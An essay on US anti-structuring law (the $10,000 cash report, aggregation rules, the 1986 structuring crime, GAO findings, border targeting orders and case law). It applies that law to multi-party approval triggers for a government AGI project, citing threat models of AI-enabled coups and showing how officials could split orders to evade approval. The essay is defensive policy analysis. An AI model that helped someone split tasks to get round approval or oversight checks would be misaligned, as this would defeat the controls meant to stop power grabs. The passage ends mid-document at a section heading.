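# Anti-structuring rules in money-laundering law as a precedent for AGI approval triggers

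## What the cash-reporting rules do and why they bear on AGI approvals

Anti-structuring rules are the parts of money-laundering law that deal with people who split a large cash transaction into smaller ones to avoid having it reported. In the United States, they developed around the requirement that a bank file a currency transaction report (CTR) with the federal government when it takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash for one person in one business day. The requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

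These rules try to stop people from evading a threshold by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. Rules with thresholds are commonly open to this kind of evasion, and so would be a rule requiring several people's consent before a government puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) to certain uses, where AGI means an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do. An official who wants to avoid asking for consent could order the work in pieces, much as a drug dealer can deposit cash in pieces.

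### Why the rules start with cash at the bank

Money laundering makes illegal proceeds look legal. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a summary by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, divides it into three steps. In placement, the launderer slips the money into the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it around, often by wire through numerous accounts, to confuse anyone trying to follow it. In integration, further transactions bring the money back looking clean. For example, a dealer might deposit $45,000 in cash, pass it through half a dozen company accounts, and receive it as a "loan" to buy a shop.

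Placement is the difficult step for the launderer, because somebody has to bring bulky cash to a regulated business whose staff can ask for identification. Until then the banknotes carry no name and leave no record, and afterwards the money can cross several borders in an afternoon through transfers that resemble millions of legitimate ones. Congress put the reporting duty at the placement step. The 1970 Act required banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people who made them and keep records that an investigator could follow later.

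The work falls to four sets of people, whose roles GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) sets out. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

The customer brings the cash and shows identification. The bank determines whether a report is due, verifies the customer's identity, identifies anyone the customer is acting for, and files the report electronically. Casinos and money services businesses, which include money transmitters, have the same duty. FinCEN writes the rules, keeps the reports in a database and analyzes them, while bank regulators and the Internal Revenue Service do most of the compliance checks. Investigators in federal, state and local agencies search the database under written agreements with FinCEN. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could also download the reports and combine them with their own records.

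A CTR is not an accusation, and supermarkets and restaurants generate them in the ordinary course of business. According to GAO, CTRs make up about 75 percent of all reports that institutions file under the Act. Investigators use them later, if at all, when they already have a name or an account number and are looking for cash connected with it.

A bank sees its own customers' transactions but knows little about what they do at other banks. FinCEN has a national view because it holds reports from every bank, but it has no record of transactions that went unreported. If a customer keeps each transaction below the reporting threshold and no bank grows suspicious, FinCEN will have nothing on that customer.

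### The splitting problem

If the bank compares each deposit with the threshold separately, the dealer with $45,000 can avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000, whereas a single deposit would trigger one. More generally, if a rule applies only to acts larger than T, a person can avoid it by dividing an act of size A into A/T pieces (rounded up), none of which exceeds T. The customer can then decide whether a report is filed by choosing how to divide the money, even though the rule was meant to depend on the total.

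Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If T fell to $1,000, the dealer would need 45 deposits, which is tedious and conspicuous but possible. The bank would also have to report every honest customer who deposited $1,500 from a garage sale.

Structuring is arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. When several people each handle a small part, it is usually called smurfing. Similar evasion occurs outside banking. American shops may sell each customer only a limited amount of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that can be made into methamphetamine, so methamphetamine makers sent buyers from store to store to purchase the legal maximum at each.

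The natural fix is to add the deposits together, but someone has to decide which ones to combine, and each way of deciding leaves a gap. If a bank adds up one person's cash over one day, the dealer can still bring in $45,000 unreported by using five days, five banks, or five helpers whom the bank does not connect with one another. Adding up deposits still helps a good deal, because using more days takes longer, using more banks increases exposure, and helpers may steal or talk. It makes splitting harder but not impossible, which is probably the most that any purely arithmetical rule can do.

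### Four layers

US law took about two decades to arrive at its present answer, which has four layers:

1. A fixed threshold. The bank must report cash above $10,000, whoever brings it and whatever the reason.
2. A rule for adding transactions together, the aggregation rule. The bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they come to more than $10,000 in a business day. The business day is the rule's time window, the period over which amounts accumulate.
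3. A crime of deliberate evasion. A person who structures cash transactions to keep the bank from reporting them commits a federal offense, even if every single transaction was small.
4. A duty to report suspicion. A bank that knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain unlawful conduct, structuring included, must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR).

These layers differ in whose state of mind counts. The customer's intent is irrelevant to the threshold and the aggregation rule. A baker who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon because the till was full triggers the same report as a trafficker who splits the money deliberately. This is crude, but it lets a teller or a computer program apply both rules without judging anybody. The aggregation rule does, however, depend on what the bank knows. If two strangers deposit money for the same hidden owner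 and the bank doesn't know they are connected, it doesn't add the deposits together.

Whether a customer is guilty of structuring depends on their purpose. Two people can make identical deposits and only one be guilty, because that person was avoiding a report while the other was depositing the day's sales. This standard can cover deposits split across weeks or several banks, where the daily total never exceeds the reporting threshold, but it requires prosecutors to prove what the person was trying to achieve.

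The duty to report suspicion depends on the bank's own assessment of the customer. The bank needs far less than proof, and its suspicion need not turn out to be right. The duty is therefore the only layer that can respond, while the deposits are still being made, to a pattern that breaks no numerical limit. It is also the layer that depends most on the diligence and good sense of private employees.

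The layers lean on one another. Without a threshold there would be nothing definite to evade, and so no crime of evading it. Without SARs, prosecutors would seldom hear about customers who stay below the line. It does not follow that someone planned the combination. GAO notes that Treasury made few changes to the CTR and its aggregation requirements after SARs arrived, even though banks now had a second means of reporting structured cash. The system accumulated, roughly in this order:

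- 1970: Congress passes the Bank Secrecy Act. The Supreme Court upholds it four years later, according to FinCEN's *BSA Timeline*.
- 1972: Treasury sets the $10,000 threshold by regulation, the Act itself having named no figure.
- 1986: Congress makes money laundering a federal crime and prohibits structuring.
- 1987: Treasury adds the aggregation rule, to deal with transactions split to escape the CTR.
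- 1990s: FinCEN comes into being in 1990, and in 1992 Congress authorizes Treasury to require SARs.
- 2025 and 2026: Congress and Treasury take up reform, mostly to reduce the burden on banks.

The cash-reporting threshold had been in place for about fifteen years before Congress and Treasury acted directly against people who split transactions to stay under it.

Current reform efforts mainly concern the reporting thresholds and how banks run their compliance programs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), introduced in March 2025 and sent from committee to the full House a year later, would raise the CTR threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A separate proposed rule, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) dates to April 7, 2026, would rework the compliance programs that banks must maintain but leave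 the $10,000 threshold unchanged. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned FinCEN's director about the threshold in July. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that higher thresholds were under consideration, along with some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

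FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold for money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the border. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order, reissued on September 2, that requires these businesses to file CTRs on cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

### The same problem in AGI approvals

Suppose that a government runs its own AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, could on a literal reading let the president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper also says that the feasibility of this is contested and that experts disagree about how likely it is.

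Such a project would put unusual power within reach of whoever gives it instructions. A leader who wants something improper from a human staff needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or call a journalist. An AGI that follows orders could make most of those people unnecessary. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Its countermeasures include distributing decision-making authority, and it offers candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI in military, cyber and other work. Forethought's shorter *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests measures including multi-party authorization and a limit on how much autonomous force any one human can command.

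Multi-party approval here means a rule that an action may go ahead only when several independent people or bodies consent. Requiring three signatures even to summarize a memo would stall a project, so the rule needs a threshold that defines which uses are serious enough to require approval.

A charter might require three independent bodies to consent before the AGI compiles profiles of more than 10,000 residents. An official who wants 200,000 profiles could then place 25 orders for 8,000 each. Each order would be within the official's own authority, so the official would get the full set without anyone else's consent. The official could also spread the orders over several months or have a dozen subordinates place them, which would be a form of smurfing. A cap on the force that one person may command has the same gap, because ten officers loyal to the same person could each stay within the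 cap and together exceed it.

The counterpart of the aggregation rule would be an aggregate-action trigger, which applies when several actions together cross a threshold that none crosses alone. The charter could also mirror the other layers by forbidding anyone to divide a task to avoid approval, and by requiring the staff, or the software that receives the orders, to report a pattern that looks like division. In this analogy, the official is the bank customer and whoever accepts the orders is the bank. Someone has to keep a record of orders across every desk that receives them, as FinCEN does across banks, and someone outside has to be able to act on it.

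The banking record can teach us only so much about AGI approvals, because cash can be added up in dollars, while an official's requests to an AGI may have no common unit. An official might ask which members of an agency would resist an unlawful instruction, and separately request a redesign of the agency's building-access system and a batch of dismissal letters. Each request is unremarkable on its own, and there is no way to total them that would reveal their purpose.

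Multi-party approval also differs from a CTR in timing, because it holds up the action until the required parties consent, whereas a bank accepts the deposit and the report is stored for later use. A false alarm at a bank therefore creates some paperwork, but in an AGI project it could delay urgent work. Missing a case could also be much worse than missing a deposit, since prosecution years later would be a poor remedy if the person responsible had by then taken control of the prosecutors.

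A bank customer does not choose the director of FinCEN, but the head of a government AGI project, or the head of the government, might well choose the people who keep the log.

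## The $10,000 report and the rule for adding transactions together

A currency transaction report (CTR) covers only physical money. Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*, part of a compliance manual for banks, explains that depositing or withdrawing banknotes is a "transaction in currency", but depositing a check or receiving a wire is not. A company can therefore move $2 million by wire without a CTR. The amount must also exceed $10,000, so a cash deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report.

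### Filing a report

If a restaurant's bookkeeper deposits $14,000 in cash takings, the bank must file a report within 15 days. The report must name the conductor (the person at the counter) and the beneficiary (the person or business the transaction is for).

The form has 57 fields by GAO's count, and a few of them can hold up to 999 entries. The bank cannot file without filling in the "critical" fields, such as names, addresses and identification numbers. Gender, occupation and industry code are technically optional, but FinCEN and bank examiners expect a bank to provide them if it knows them. Yet GAO estimated that about 75 percent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the industry code.

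Banks and credit unions filed about 84 percent of CTRs in fiscal year 2023, casinos about 10 percent and money services businesses about 4 percent. Three large banks filed nearly 30 percent.

Banks and credit unions, unlike casinos and money services businesses, may exempt some customers from the report. Other banks and government bodies qualify without any paperwork. For a company listed on a major stock exchange, the bank files a form once and then reviews the exemption every year. The same procedure covers firms that often withdraw more than $10,000 to pay employees in cash. It also covers unlisted businesses that get no more than half of their revenue from activities FinCEN considers ineligible, such as selling cars, running lotteries or transmitting money.

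Banks make little use of these exemptions. Large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the report. If a gas station also sells lottery tickets and money transfers, the bank has to work out what share of the station's revenue comes from those sales, and keep checking. Smaller banks said that many of their business customers don't qualify. The two main stock exchanges list about 6,000 companies, while the CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. A list of routine AGI uses that need no approval could also go largely unused if proving that a use belonged on the list took longer than asking for approval.

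### What the bank has to add together

According to eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the government's online text of the regulation, transactions are added together only if they are "by or on behalf of any person" and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank for this purpose.

Four cases show what each phrase does. The customer is the same throughout.

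| What the customer does | Report due? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $6,000 into an account in the morning and $5,000 into it in the afternoon | Yes, for $11,000 | Same beneficiary, same business day |
| Pays in $6,000 and takes out $5,000 on the same day | No | The bank totals cash in and cash out separately |
| Pays in $9,500 on each of two business days | No | The count starts again each business day |
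| Pays in $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Each institution counts only its own transactions |

If the two banks in the last row were branches of one bank, the deposits would total $12,000 at a single institution, and a bank that knew of both would have to report them. The business day can differ from the calendar day. BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions* defines it as the day on which a bank routinely posts transactions to accounts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), cash that arrives at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day. So if a customer puts $9,500 in the night safe on Saturday and hands over another $9,500 on Monday, the two count as one reportable deposit of $19,000.

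Most of the difficulty in applying the rule comes from the words "by or on behalf of", which require the bank to keep two sets of running totals, one for the people who bring the cash and one for the people or businesses they bring it for. A courier who deposits $6,000 for a bakery and $5,000 for an unrelated florist triggers a report because one person conducted both transactions, even though neither business came near the threshold. Two employees who deposit $6,000 and $5,000 for the same bakery also trigger a report, because both deposits were made on the bakery's behalf.

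Common ownership alone is not enough reason to add companies' transactions together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* makes the decision depend on all the facts and circumstances. That ruling concerned a Mr. Smith, who was the main owner of three companies and paid all their employees from one account. FinCEN's later guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, describes the ruling as specific to an owner who made a practice of paying one company's expenses with another's money.

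The rule can be hard to apply even to a married couple's deposits. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint* (2012) considers a wife who puts $4,000 into the couple's joint account and a husband who puts $7,000 into the account of a business for which both can sign. It concludes that no report is due, because different people made the deposits for different beneficiaries. That seems debatable, since the regulation covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person, and the husband made one of the deposits and co-owned the account that received the other.

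The rule applies only if the institution knows the transactions are linked, so it matters what counts as the institution's knowledge. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a separate ruling under the same title, concerns a customer who gave cash to two agents of one money transmitter on the same day, to be wired to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the license holder they both worked for knew about both. Because the rule refers to the institution's knowledge, the license holder probably could not treat the two as separate.

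The rule for casinos, unlike the rule for banks, defines what the business counts as knowing. According to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino knows what any employee learns on the job, including from the casino's own books, records and logs. The casino rule also adds up cash over a "gaming day" instead of a business day.

The condition about knowledge looks like the most dangerous one to copy for AGI approvals, because it would give the people in charge a reason to keep the desks' logs separate so that nobody knew which orders belonged together. The casino version is better in this respect, but it also works only if somebody has kept a record to examine.

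### Windows and links in Canada and the EU

In Canada, a business must report when it receives C$10,000 or more in cash. Under the 24-hour rule, it adds together smaller amounts received within 24 consecutive hours if it knows that the same person brought them or that they are for the same person. FINTRAC, Canada's counterpart to FinCEN, requires each business to choose when its 24 hours begin and keep to that time.

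In practice this fixed window is close to the American business day, and it has the same weakness. A customer who learns when it ends can deposit C$9,500 an hour before and C$9,500 an hour after. A rolling window, always covering the previous 24 hours, would catch those two deposits but miss a customer who waited 25 hours. Against a patient customer, the window's length matters more than whether it is fixed or rolling, and one day is very short.

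The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624, most of which applies from July 2027, is looser. It requires firms to check the identity of occasional customers before transactions of €10,000 or more, and it bars traders from taking more than €10,000 in cash. Both rules also cover amounts split across linked transactions. The regulation defines these as two or more transactions with identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, over a specific period, but it doesn't set the length of that period. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must draft criteria for identifying linked transactions.

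The European wording could cover the $9,500 deposits on two successive days, which the American rule doesn't, as well as a pattern that ran for a month. But a teller can't apply it by arithmetic. Somebody has to decide whether two payments have a similar purpose, and two firms may well decide differently. An AGI charter would probably have to rely on such judgments, because a reviewer can't add up requests that have no common unit and might have little except their origin and purpose to compare.

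### What GAO found

From January 2023 to December 2024, GAO examined whether the reports are worth the trouble. It analyzed FinCEN's data on the about 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies that could search the reports directly, and 60 percent answered. It interviewed 13 banks and credit unions, along with regulators, industry groups and privacy advocates.

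Over the decade, investigators accessed about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports through FinCEN's search portal. When GAO added the internal records of agencies that download the data, it found that in fiscal year 2023 investigators accessed fewer than 3 percent of the decade's reports. Even after nine years, they had accessed only 7.6 percent of the reports filed in 2014.

These percentages are rough. An investigator who downloads a batch of up to 5,000 reports may never read them, while one who reads a summary on the search screen leaves no access record. Comparisons between kinds of report can also mislead. In 2023 investigators accessed 52 percent of the reports that named more than 50 parties, against 2.3 percent of those that named one to five, but a report with hundreds of names will match more searches regardless of its value. Some officials complained that such reports are hard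 to interpret and produce false matches.

The database can be useful even if most reports are never accessed, just as a fingerprint collection is useful even though most prints never match a crime scene. GAO estimated that 96 percent of the agencies used CTRs between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Officials also said that criminals change their behavior to avoid the reports, which exposes the criminals in other ways, for instance when a bank reports suspected splitting. Counting accessed CTRs doesn't measure that benefit.

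However, the agencies were rating a tool that others pay for, and few could point to results. Only about 13 percent tracked their use of CTRs. IRS criminal investigators, who did keep count, traced about 35 cases a year to CTRs. An estimated 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently without CTRs by using suspicious activity reports. I read the survey mainly as evidence that investigators like having the data, not as proof that CTRs are effective.

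Aggregation drew some of the strongest complaints. Many institutions named adding up transactions by conductor, the person at the counter, as a key difficulty. That person is often not a customer of the bank, and a teller who accepts $3,000 in the morning cannot tell whether the same person will return with $8,000. Even large banks with ample legal advice disagree about what the rule requires. Some banks record the conductor's identity for every cash transaction, one large bank starts at $500, and three others do so only above $10,000.

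One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and Customs and Border Protection officials said that big consolidated reports may combine unrelated transactions and hide the money trail. Two banks proposed adding up transactions only by beneficiary, and no longer by conductor. That would be simpler, but a courier could then spread cash over a dozen people's accounts in one day without triggering a report. Investigators would also lose information they value, since a CTR may identify the person who carried the money when ordinary bank records do not.

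GAO recommended that FinCEN remove little-used fields from CTRs, clarify the aggregation rule, measure how useful the reports are and reduce the number of reports that nobody uses. FinCEN agreed with all four, but GAO still lists them as open. In 2025, FinCEN replied that it was still working on the analysis for reviews that Congress had wanted by January 2022.

### How inflation moved the threshold

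Treasury has kept the threshold at $10,000 since 1972, when that was about a year's income for a typical household. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so the rule has become much stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it.

Filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains only part of the increase, because software has also become better than tellers at spotting transactions that belong together. But GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut them by 65 percent in 2023.

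It is unclear how much money that would save. FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes, which GAO converts to about $3.40. Several banks put the cost higher, at $10 to $81, because managers and compliance staff check the tellers' work. For 20.9 million reports, the total is about $71 million a year on FinCEN's estimate and $1.7 billion on the banks' highest figure.

An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought that a higher reporting threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent thought a lower one would help. Homeland Security Investigations argued that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold. The Internal Revenue Service's investigators expected fewer leads, and they disputed GAO's suggestion that Treasury could raise the threshold without making currency transaction reports less useful.

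GAO's data gives some support for a higher threshold, since investigators accessed a larger share of the reports above $50,000 (3.4 percent) than of those below (2.2 percent). Yet reports of $20,000 or less were so numerous that they made up more than half of those accessed. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed most of the paperwork, but also most of the reports that investigators looked at. That loss would matter less if other sources could have replaced those reports, but the survey offers only the agencies' guesses about whether they could.

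In a letter of June 9, 2026, which Orrick (2026) summarizes, Representative Warren Davidson and other House Republicans asked FinCEN to raise the thresholds for both CTRs and suspicious activity reports. They put the annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion. If the banks' highest estimate is close to right, CTRs account for only a small part of that. The House bill would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, about two-fifths of its 1972 value in 2023 dollars, and adjust it for inflation so that its value doesn't erode again. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute has gone further, urging regulators to raise every Bank Secrecy Act threshold with inflation as the benchmark.

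Treasury has so far only made statements about the thresholds. Roland reports that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July that they were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership". In September, Bessent suggested that the length of a customer's relationship with the bank might count. Under that kind of rule, a new customer's $15,000 deposit might need a report while the same deposit from a customer of twenty years did not, and launderers would have a reason to acquire old businesses with old accounts.

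In November the government also dropped a plan to lower a different threshold. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the threshold for keeping and passing on information about certain cross-border transfers will stay at $3,000. The $10,000 threshold for CTRs was still in force.

### Lowering the line near the Mexican border

In March 2025, while Congress debated a higher threshold, FinCEN required money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions of $200 or more. It did so through a geographic targeting order, which a 1988 law lets Treasury use to impose extra reporting in a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time.

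The order was meant to prevent splitting by setting the reporting threshold so low that staying below it would be impractical. FinCEN's staff chose $200 to cover nearly all the transactions that drug cartels could use to stay below $10,000, according to a memo quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The government conceded that this would cover nearly all the lawful transactions too.

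One of the businesses that sued told the court it expected its CTRs to rise from 10 a month to 3,288, and another expected a rise from 5 to 6,000. FinCEN estimates that filers of this type spend about 24 minutes on each report. At that rate, the first business would have needed about 1,300 hours a month, or about eight full-time employees working only on these reports.

The order was also easy to avoid, because it didn't cover banks or payment apps, and some of the ZIP codes it covered were next to others it didn't. The court faulted FinCEN for not considering how cartels would respond. It also noted that the government could not say whether FinCEN had the capacity to act on the new reports. A lack of capacity would be worse for AGI approvals, because an approving body has to answer every request, while FinCEN can store reports without reading them.

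The court blocked the order for the businesses in the case in May 2025. It found that FinCEN had probably needed to consult the public first, and that the order was probably arbitrary and probably violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A second Texas judge adopted that reasoning in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reports that a Fifth Circuit judge hearing the government's appeal suggested the choice of ZIP codes was "random".

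In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that a one-owner business in San Diego had won in the California case (Koh, 2026, *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN*). According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), the court reasoned that an order covering every money services business in an area of more than a million people is in substance a general rule, so FinCEN should have invited public comment, and that it should have considered what compliance would cost. In the one week the order applied to it, the business lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers to whom the owner explained the new requirement. A competitor outside the covered area was a five-minute drive away. Judge Lee dissented, finding the evidence of irreparable harm too thin. The majority did not decide the Fourth Amendment question (Papers, Please!, 2026, *9th Circuit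 upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order*).

These rulings are preliminary, and they deal more with how FinCEN acted than with whether a low threshold can work. Meanwhile, FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 and added two Arizona counties in September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs* (2025). The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027. It gives businesses 30 days to file and exempts those protected by an injunction. Although its title refers to the southwest border, it also covers San Juan County, New Mexico, which borders Colorado.

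The newest order also seems to let customers avoid a CTR by splitting up a transaction, which the aggregation rule exists to prevent. The $200 order covered each transaction "or series of transactions" by or for one person, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Novedades Y Servicios, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. The current order covers each cash transaction between $1,000 and $10,000 but has no clause for adding smaller ones together, and the general aggregation rule applies only to totals above $10,000. Read literally, the order requires no CTR from a business whose customer sends $900 five times in one afternoon, although FinCEN encourages the business to file a suspicious activity report if the customer seems to be avoiding the $1,000 threshold.

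## The crime of splitting transactions

The aggregation rule does not cover a customer who deposits $9,500 on each of two business days, but the customer commits a federal crime if they chose those amounts to prevent a report. This crime, which Congress created in 1986, is an exception to an older default in American law that people may arrange their affairs to stay below a legal threshold.

### The older default

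In 1862 Congress taxed bank checks of $20 or more at two cents each. In *United States v. Isham* (1873), the Supreme Court considered a man who owes $20 and pays with two $10 checks, avoiding the tax. The Court saw nothing illegal in this, even though the government lost money it might reasonably have expected. *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a Supreme Court case on structuring, quotes the passage and adds a newer example. At the time, many taxpayers gave someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, staying within the yearly limit for gifts that need no tax report.

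This default gives people fair warning. Someone who reads that a tax starts at $20 can rely on that figure without guessing what Congress would have thought of two $10 checks. If lawmakers dislike the result, they can change the law.

### The gap before 1986

The Bank Secrecy Act let Treasury require reports from banks and from anyone else who took part in a cash transaction, but Treasury required them only from financial institutions. No rule governed how a bank customer divided up cash.

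Prosecutors charged splitters anyway, under general criminal laws. *United States v. Scanio*, an appeal decided in 1990, lists the charges they used: willfully causing a bank to fail to file a report, concealing a material fact from the government, and conspiracy. None of these charges fit well, because the bank had no duty to file a report and nobody had a duty to disclose the splitting.

The federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a "circuit", disagreed about whether such charges could succeed. Oscar Tobon-Builes had used several names, some of them false, to turn about $185,200 in cash into some 21 cashier's checks (checks that a bank draws on its own funds), each for less than $10,000. A jury convicted him of concealment, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (Gibson, 1983). Tobon-Builes had argued that he couldn't be guilty of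 concealing transactions he had no duty to report. The court considered it enough that he knew about the banks' reports and had deliberately split his transactions to prevent them.

Two years later, in *United States v. Anzalone*, the First Circuit (1985) came to the opposite conclusion. On one day in November 1980, the defendant bought three checks totaling more than $25,000 from a Boston bank, and by December 1 he had bought nine more for another $75,000. No check exceeded $10,000. The court reversed his conviction because neither the Act nor the regulations had warned customers that splitting was illegal. If the government wanted customers to disclose split transactions, the court wrote, "let it require so in plain language". The court also pointed out that the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had told Congress in 1981 that the regulations did not specifically prohibit splitting.

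One judge agreed with the result but was less sure about the first day, when the defendant bought three $8,500 checks from the same bank, one at its East Boston branch and two from different tellers at another branch. The judge thought the bank already had a duty to report those purchases, and that the defendant may have been trying to hide this duty from the bank. The later purchases, made on separate days, only kept a duty to report from arising.

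Rulings varied even within one circuit. The Eleventh Circuit, which had upheld Tobon-Builes's conviction, later rejected liability in *U.S. v. Denemark*, where a man buying a $155,000 house had made 14 cash transactions at 14 banks. In such cases, some courts reasoned that a customer could not be an accessory when the bank had no duty to add the transactions together.

The Fifth Circuit had meanwhile upheld the conviction of a bank's chairman who split a $45,000 cash transaction into five bundles of $9,000. The First Circuit distinguished that case because the chairman owed his own bank a duty to disclose what he was doing. An official who splits orders to an AGI is more like the chairman than like an ordinary customer, since the official already has duties to the institution. But relying on those duties would be risky. If a charter required only the staff who accept orders to seek approval,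 the official could argue, as Anzalone did, that no rule applied to the person placing them. The charter should therefore explicitly forbid officials to split orders.

### What Congress prohibited

Congress closed the gap with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, describes the new offense as a response to launderers who moved drug money through split cash transactions. A Senate committee reported that the bill would codify *Tobon-Builes* and negate *Anzalone*. In the committee's example, a person who used $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, to prevent a report would be liable. Someone who split $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be liable, because even the full $2,000 needed no report.

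Congress worked quickly and left little explanation of the final wording. The Supreme Court noted that more than 20 reports accompanied the bills that fed into the larger drug law of 1986, but none accompanied the version that passed.

The offense is section 5324 of title 31, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It covers five kinds of conduct:

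- **Causing a bank not to file a required report.** A customer might deposit $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day, hoping that the bank won't connect the deposits.
- **Causing a bank to file a false or incomplete report.** A customer might deposit $15,000 and lie about whose money it is.
- **Structuring a transaction.** A customer might deposit $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday.
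- **Assisting.** A friend might knowingly take one of the bundles to the bank.
- **Attempting any of these.** The plan need not succeed.

In each case, a purpose standard applies: the person must be acting to evade the reporting or recordkeeping rules.

Parallel provisions cover cash payments to businesses that aren't financial institutions, and money that people carry across the border. Since 2001, section 5324 has also covered the evasion of geographic targeting orders, such as the one for businesses near the Mexican border. Splitting cash to stay below that order's $1,000 threshold therefore seems to be a crime, even if the business doesn't have to file a currency transaction report.

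The statute doesn't define "structure", but the Department of the Treasury did in a 1989 final rule. According to QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1010.100(xx) General Definitions*, a person can structure alone or with others, using cash transactions of any size, at one or more institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner". The transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day.

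The definition thus covers transactions split across days or banks, which the aggregation rule misses. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, a customer who deposits $9,900 on different days to prevent a report is structuring, even though the bank doesn't add the deposits together. An Internal Revenue Service manual, *Overview*, says the definition was not meant to give banks more to report.

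Casey Paul exchanged a $74,500 cashier's check for eight smaller ones and cashed them over several days, knowing that the bank would not report withdrawals of that size. In *United States v. Paul* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit held that whether the bank had to file a report was "wholly irrelevant" to whether Paul had structured the transactions.

The crime can extend this far because it depends on a plan, which can last for years. The aggregation rule needs a cutoff, since otherwise a bank would have to add up every deposit a customer had ever made. A charter for AGI approvals could likewise have software add up orders over a fixed period and ban deliberate splitting to cover longer schemes.

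### Lawful money counts too

Prosecutors don't have to show that the cash came from crime. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man who made transactions of $5,000 to nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks. A jury convicted him based on two transactions from a single day, although prosecutors never alleged that the money came from crime.

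A person may structure transactions for reasons other than hiding something from the government. The Supreme Court mentioned people who make small deposits because they fear that a bank's reports will attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. These motives don't excuse someone who keeps deposits small to prevent the report.

The source of the money can still matter as evidence. In November 1987 Ronald and Betty Davenport, who had about $100,000 in cash, made ten deposits totaling $81,500 at several branches of two banks. Each deposit was below $10,000, but some were made on the same day at branches of the same bank. The deposits were added together and reported, and a federal agent asked the couple about them. They said that Mr. Davenport had inherited the money from his father. Evidence at their trial showed that the father had lived in a car for his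 last six months and had been buried at public expense.

Posner (1991), in *United States v. Davenport*, reasoned that the couple would have had no incentive to hide a genuine inheritance of that size, because it was too small to be taxed. But stolen money is taxable income, so a thief has a reason to avoid reports. The weakness of the inheritance story therefore helped to prove that the couple split their deposits to avoid a report. Mrs. Davenport, a bank teller, had also readily told the agent that this was their purpose.

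### One scheme, one offense

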